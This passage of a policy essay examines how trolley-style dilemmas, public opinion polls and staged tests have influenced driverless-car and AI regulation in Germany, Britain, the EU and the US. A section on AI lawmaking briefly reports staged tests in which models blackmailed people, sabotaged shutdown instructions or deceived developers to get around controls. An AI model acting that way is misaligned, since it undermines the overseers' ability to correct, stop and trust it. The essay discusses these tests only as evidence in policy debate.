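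Paulo and colleagues reply that sailors in a lifeboat are a poor model for regulating traffic. The sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a legislature can decide in advance how millions of cars should behave. It can also change the law, and public preferences are one legitimate reason to do so. This seems right, because if researchers could only ask about preferences that already matched the law, they could never find out that people wanted it changed.

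Königs himself does not think the eight differences make trolley cases useless. He draws a different lesson, which begins with two famous versions. In one, much like Foot's, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people to one. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and condemn pushing the man, although each act kills one person to save five. Königs treats this as a paradox, because three plausible beliefs conflict:

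1. Killing one to save five is permissible in the first case and wrong in the second.
2. The two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.
3. If two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally, the same act is permissible in both or in neither.

Optimists respond by rejecting the second belief. They look for a principle that explains people's reactions, such as a ban on using someone as a means. The principle must also be plausible in its own right. If our reactions turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, we would stop trusting those reactions rather than decide that hair colour matters morally.

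Königs doubts that anyone will find a principle that passes this test. He thinks our reactions to particular cases are probably responses to things that don't matter, and that people who work on the ethics of driverless cars should rely on more general judgments instead. The passenger's seat is a good example of what he means. People chose as if those in front seats deserved less protection, a principle nobody would defend.

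His advice would favour Bigman and Gray's questions about policy over the Moral Machine's questions about individual crashes. But general judgments also depend on the format. Removing one contrast in the wording that flattered equality lowered support for it by up to 27 points. General principles can also sound better than they are. Someone might sincerely agree that cars should ignore age and then be appalled by a car that spared two old men and killed a toddler. It isn't obvious that the principle, rather than the reaction, is right.

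### Using the answers to make policy

*'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking* (Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin, 2019), a letter to *Nature*, objects to basing policy on the results. Baruch Fischhoff had led the original research on dread, so he is unlikely to think public opinion about risk is worthless. *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* is harsher and calls the results "morally monstrous". Harris compares the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be.

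The Moral Machine's creators claim less than this suggests. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word and need not give priority to children, even though the public seems to want it. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team's article in Behavioral Scientist, describes the role of such surveys as "modest yet valuable" and calls for responsible oversight. The team argues mainly that people won't use a car whose rules they find repugnant, so governments should know about the conflict before the first crash.

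That is a good reason to collect the answers but not to follow them. An official who programmed cars with the nine averages would make them favor executives over homeless people, which visitors rejected when they got the sliders. Dewitt and colleagues are right about this. The results are more useful as a warning of how the public might react. Germany's ethics code, for instance, rules out distinctions by age, and Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. That prediction could be right even if most people tell a pollster that all lives count equally.

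Harris also complains that the visitors were uninformed and answered without thinking, as if playing a game. Paulo and colleagues agree that majorities can be wrong. If 70% of a population is elderly, for example, a vote to save the elderly proves little. But they add that research has not shown that philosophers' intuitions about cases are more reliable than anyone else's. The order and framing of the questions influence philosophers too. If philosophers' intuitions are no more reliable, governments can't solve the problem by asking experts to react to the same pictures.

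### Other ways to ask

Most driving involves no deadly choices. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy about ordinary driving. In one story, a parent is late taking a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The researchers randomly varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child got to school on time or missed it because of a minor accident. Participants rated how acceptable the parent's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

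All three details mattered. Good drivers who obeyed the rules received an average rating of 7.8, while bad drivers who broke them received 2.9. Good drivers who broke the rules and bad drivers who obeyed them received similar ratings, at 4.6 and 4.7. The researchers had also used a questionnaire to sort the philosophers by whether they cared most about character, duties or consequences. They were surprised to find that these groups did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave each detail.

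It is encouraging that people with different theories agree about a yellow light, because makers of driverless cars need rules for yellow lights far more often than rules for choosing victims. But the findings are preliminary. A second story, about driving a cat to the vet, produced no reliable pattern, and the researchers left it out of their later analyses. All the drivers were human, and it is unclear what would count as good character in a car. Participants also knew how each trip had ended, so they may have blamed drivers for bad luck. Nobody has tested whether changing the format would alter these ratings as much as it altered the Moral Machine's.

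Researchers can also keep the life-and-death choice but state the odds. The experiments described earlier on swerving under uncertainty and on positioning a car in German traffic suggest this is worthwhile. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* argues that previous experiments mostly ignored each party's risk of injury, although it is critical to people's decisions.

Stated odds can reveal how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Suppose a pedestrian will certainly die if the car stays on course, while swerving puts the passenger at some risk. Someone wants the car to swerve if the passenger's chance of dying is below 40%, and to stay on course if it is higher. At 40% the two options are equally bad, so if this person is weighing up expected harm:

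1 × value of the pedestrian's life = 0.4 × value of the passenger's life

The usual dilemma, in which either the passenger or the pedestrian is certain to die, would show only that this person protects the passenger. It would not distinguish them from someone who would let the pedestrian die to spare the passenger a 1% risk. However, the method is limited because the risks in ordinary driving are far smaller than 40%, and people are bad at telling tiny probabilities apart.

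Neither method gives people a chance to hear objections and think again. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose using the public's answers as a starting point for reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Policymakers would do this with survey data, looking for agreement between what the public prefers and what the main ethical theories support. A widespread preference for saving more lives would probably survive because those theories also support it, but a preference for the rich would not.

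This approach addresses the dispute between Königs and the defenders of cases by letting each kind of judgment correct the other. But whoever runs the process can call any inconvenient preference a bias. Letting members of the public do the deliberating would reduce that risk, but there seem to be few if any published results on how deliberation changes people's answers to these dilemmas.

An experiment could fill the gap by asking a representative sample to answer both the forced choices and the questions that allow equal treatment. A random half would then spend a weekend hearing from engineers, lawyers and people injured in crashes, and arguing with each other. Everyone would answer both sets of questions again a month later. If deliberation brought people's answers to the two formats closer together, it would be helping them work out what they think. The other half's answers would show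 how stable people's views are without deliberation, which none of the studies in this debate has measured.

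## From public fear to regulation

A frightening story can help produce a law only if it makes people want rules and a government then acts on what they want. In one experiment, an article about the risks of AI lowered people's opinion of the technology much more than it raised their support for regulation. One likely reason is that most people already wanted AI regulated.

### Which attitudes predict support

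Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint, from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

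Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a risk to society, among older, richer and better-educated people, and among those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI. Political ideology, occupation and trust in government made no significant difference. The link with knowledge is evidence against the idea that people want rules only because films have misled them, although three questions are a crude test of knowledge.

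Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of regulation people wanted. In this kind of experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, as the features of the Moral Machine's dilemmas did. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

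The aim mattered most. People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *x* = 0.56, so *x* ≈ 0.6

People had a clear but not overwhelming preference for safety, choosing it about three times in five when they had to give up innovation for it. They also chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, so the order on the screen had nearly as large an effect as the proposal's aim. Random assignment stops this order effect from biasing the results, but the effect suggests that many people did not feel strongly about the choice.

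The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or its consequences unpredictable, and among those who expected it to harm them personally. This resembles findings from older research on dread and unfamiliar risks, but the survey cannot show whether fear made people want safer rules. Its questions were also about risk in general, so the answers do not distinguish worry about unemployment from worry about extinction.

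Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and found that the demand for safety was about equally strong in all three. This suggests that images of killer robots are not the main reason for the demand, because it should then have been strongest for warfare.

### Support without fear of losing control

A German telephone survey from June 2023 asked more directly about the fear in the stock story about advanced AI. It asked 1,506 people whether they were afraid that AI would become uncontrollable, and whether there should be legal requirements for it. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that help to predict one another. The probability of each answer depends directly only on its "parents", the answers with arrows pointing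 to it:

P(all the answers) = product of P(each answer | its parents)

A computer searched for the diagram that best fitted the data, within limits the researchers set. For example, the diagram could not show an opinion about AI affecting someone's age. The arrows show which answers predict others but do not prove that one causes another.

About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements. Cremaschi and colleagues calculated that fear of uncontrollable AI explained only 0.4% of the variance in support for these requirements, but 87.7% of the variance in whether people thought the European Union's planned AI regulation was strict enough.

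The 87.7% figure seems to describe variation in the network's predictions, not in people's actual answers, which vary for many reasons besides fear. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the planned regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. That gap is large, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether individuals gave that answer.

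Combining the article's tables shows that about 91% of the most fearful people would want legal requirements, compared with about 88% of the least fearful. Fear of losing control seems to have much more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want any. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing to "legal requirements", and when 90% already agree, fear can't raise the figure much.

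Americans' views on regulation depend more on how they expect AI to turn out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83% among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 57% among those who expected equal good and harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive effect.

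The most pessimistic group was 22% of the sample. If its members had answered like the people who expected equal good and harm, the national figure would have fallen by about six points:

0.22 × (83 − 57) ≈ 5.7

That would still leave a majority of about 59%. Some of the pessimists were probably thinking about jobs or electricity bills, so fear of catastrophe must account for even less of the total.

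### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely U.S. voters, taken on June 10 and 11. The institute calls its research independent, but it campaigns for stricter regulation of advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding high support. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
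|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
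| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Support was highest on the question with the least attractive alternative, which was to leave all responsibility for illegal uses to the people who use AI. Respondents were also told in that question that the standards would stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. Either feature could have raised support. The eight questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range is not due to wording alone.

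Public support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. When people had to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no rules for its AI, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% chose it when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. Similarly, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory standards. A campaigner could cite the 57% and 63% figures to claim that most Americans want a ban, though most would rather have rules.

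The institute also found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Quinnipiac found the same level of support for independent safety standards. These figures probably overstate how much people would give up for such rules, because the off-switch question included no trade-off and people tend to agree with survey statements. Even so, on the poll's least favourable question, more than twice as many people supported oversight as opposed it, and that margin is too large for wording alone to explain.

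### The German rule on unavoidable harm

Majorities like these do not always lead to laws, and some laws have little to do with public opinion. Germany is the clearest case of a dilemma scenario influencing legislation. In 2016 its transport minister appointed 14 experts to write ethical rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge led the group, which included managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop and the president of the national automobile club.

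The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) describes a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the cliff or risk killing several children playing in the road. The commission used this story mainly to ask who should make the decision. A driver who chooses the cliff risks their own life, but a programmer who chooses it in advance decides that someone else should die. The commission concluded that nobody could program a car's response to a genuine dilemma in an ethically unquestionable way, and that manufacturers should design cars to avoid such dilemmas.

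It still required cars to protect people before animals or property, and barred them from choosing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also barred people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who are not involved.

The commission could not fully agree on whether a car should save the larger number of people. Its report includes an argument comparing casualty-minimising software to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but everyone can reasonably want it if it lowers everyone's risk and nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. The commission thought this could justify software that reduces the total number of injuries, but it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission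 left open whether the answer should differ when everyone involved is already in danger.

Four years later, the German government put some of these limits into a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must give no further weight to personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). A parliamentary committee backed an amended version of the bill, and this provision became law that summer.

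The table compares the German rules with the preferences of visitors to the Moral Machine.

| Moral Machine preference | Effect | German rules |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Agree |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Commission divided; provision silent |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Forbid |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 | Not settled |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | Forbid |
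| Fit people over less fit | 0.16 | Forbid |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Forbid |

The commission reported more than a year before the Moral Machine's results appeared, so it was not overruling these visitors. Its ban on using personal characteristics is also closer to public opinion than the table suggests, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants, when given the option, wanted cars to ignore gender and age. The gap is more serious on the number of lives, because people consistently want cars to save the larger group and the provision does not specify whether cars should do so.

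According to the bill's explanatory notes, the provision is meant to reflect the Ethics Commission's central finding about dilemmas. This is unusually direct evidence that a scenario influenced the wording of a law, but it is not evidence that public fear did. The German government wanted to allow driverless cars into regular service and warned that waiting would endanger the country's lead in the technology. The law permitted the cars while also addressing dilemmas.

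Another part of the bill may be more useful for judging how much dilemmas matter. Owners must store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and the vehicle authority may collect it to monitor safety. Investigators could search these records for cases where every option would have hurt someone, which no crash database now counts.

### General safety standards in Europe and Britain

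In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group advising the European Commission doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. The group, whose chair Jean-François Bonnefon had helped create the Moral Machine, recommended instead judging the car by how it distributes risk throughout its driving, and by whether that distribution improves safety and reduces inequalities between types of road user.

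Bonnefon and his colleagues had already proposed a similar approach to the statistical trolley problem. It lets regulators measure outcomes such as injury rates for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers. But someone who wants to know in advance whether a car could choose a victim by age may find it less reassuring than the German rule, which explicitly forbids this.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no rule for choosing between victims. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This standard is stricter than the German commission's demand for some reduction in harm compared with human driving, and it partly satisfies good drivers who object to a car that is only better than average.

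The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The German commission had wanted an independent agency to do similar work, because it thought dilemmas depended too much on the details of each case to settle in advance. Britain can therefore respond to a dilemma after it happens, while the German provision rules out some responses beforehand. Neither country requires a car to sacrifice its passenger to save more people. In the early American surveys, people said they would be much less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a rule.

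### Films and staged tests in AI lawmaking

Lawmakers working on advanced AI have used both fiction and staged tests. At a US House committee hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was working on a bill to keep highly capable AI in line with human values. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. Anthropic had published its blackmail test the month before.

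That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. The bill covers dangers including systems that undermine human oversight or resist being shut down. Researchers had already reported such behaviour in staged tests, which may have influenced the bill's choice of dangers, but people had also worried about it for decades.

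California went further in the same month and passed a law, SB 53, that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, a distinction that many headlines about Anthropic's blackmail test had missed. Anthropic would therefore not have to report that test as an incident, although the same conduct in ordinary use might qualify.

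The history of SB 53 shows why citing a test in support of a law doesn't mean the test prompted it. Before the blackmail test, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had already got a stricter AI safety bill through the legislature in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025 that evidence for concerns about losing control had grown since their March draft. Wiener expanded SB 53 the next month. The tests can't have given him the idea of an AI safety law, but they may have strengthened his case and affected the definitions.

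The evidence that a test led to regulation would be stronger if a legislator changed sides and gave the test as the reason, or if a clause appeared in a draft only after the test. Even then, the legislator might be citing the test to justify a decision made for other reasons.

Staged tests can also reach lawmakers through polls. The AI Policy Institute says it asked voters about an off switch partly because models had sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. Campaigners can then present the 86% who agreed as a public demand for action, but voters might have agreed just as readily without the tests.

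Much lawmaking on AI does not involve such dramatic scenarios. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by US state committees, found that the committees treated AI as unavoidable and revolutionary, and regulation as a way to manage its risks. When they discussed biased algorithms, for example, they tended to reduce the problem to a matter of requiring risk assessments. They also took up the subject only after people were using AI widely. A lawmaker can support requiring risk assessments without imagining that AI will escape human control.

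Public support has had limited influence on federal policy. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated support for all eight combinations of the features in their experiment. The least popular combination aimed at innovation, relied on companies and applied nationally. They considered this combination close to the current American approach. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Six months later, only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

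Politicians can ignore a large majority if few of its members vote on the issue. In the poll that asked voters for their two most important issues, only 6% named AI. The companies that would have to obey AI rules care about them far more than voters do. Similarly, despite talks on autonomous weapons, widespread opposition has not led to a treaty.

### The cost of delay

Fear can lead to more deaths if it delays a technology that would save lives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

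The estimate depends on people using the cars and on the cars improving with experience. If crashes by barely safer cars frightened the public away, starting early could save fewer lives. This is plausible, since fear rose after the 2018 crashes.

A rough calculation shows what a delay might cost now. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of driving and prevent 80% of the deaths in that share:

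40,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 3,200 lives a year

The 80% figure is an assumption based on Waymo's record for injuries rather than deaths, and the calculation treats every mile as equally dangerous. But even if the true figure is half as large, a rule that delayed the cars for one year because of a very rare dilemma would need a strong justification. The Ethics Commission partly accepted this reasoning. It said that introducing safer automated cars may be ethically required, but it objected to forcing people to use them.

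After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. These deaths attracted far less attention than the accident. Deaths from delaying driverless cars would be similarly hard to notice, because nobody can identify the people the cars would have saved.

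But regulation does not always slow a technology down. The German bill requires manufacturers to declare that their cars meet the technical requirements, and the government expected this to increase public trust. If a rule against choosing victims by age makes people more willing to ride, it could save lives by speeding up adoption, even if no car ever faces that choice.

### The cost of ignoring a warning

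The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real danger as science fiction. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and concluded that governments had regulated something harmless in only four. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question.

This suggests that people are too quick to call a warning a false alarm. It does not show that regulation usually does more good than harm, because regulators can still respond to a real danger with an excessive rule. Most of the cases also concerned health and the environment, where scientists could eventually look for harm, but they have much less to examine in an AI system that has never escaped control.

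Price's expected-value reasoning about warnings also applies to laws. If a law lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected benefit to people now alive would be:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives

Delay could cancel this benefit. If the same law postponed by one month a medical advance that would save 100,000 people a year, the delay would cause about 8,300 additional deaths, and the two effects would be almost equal. Opponents of regulation already argue that it could delay new drugs, and 57% of Americans in the Annenberg survey expected AI to benefit medical research.

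Both figures in this comparison are invented, and there seem to be no reliable estimates to replace them. The median researcher's 5% estimate is about how serious the danger of extinction might be, not how much any particular law would reduce it. A law could also increase the danger, for example by moving development to a country with weaker rules.

Some rules are easier to defend because they impose little burden and provide the missing information. The German bill called for a review of the new rules after 2023, which gave the government a chance to correct them. California's requirement to report incidents should delay AI very little, and the reports could show whether the behaviour that alarms people in staged tests also occurs in ordinary use.
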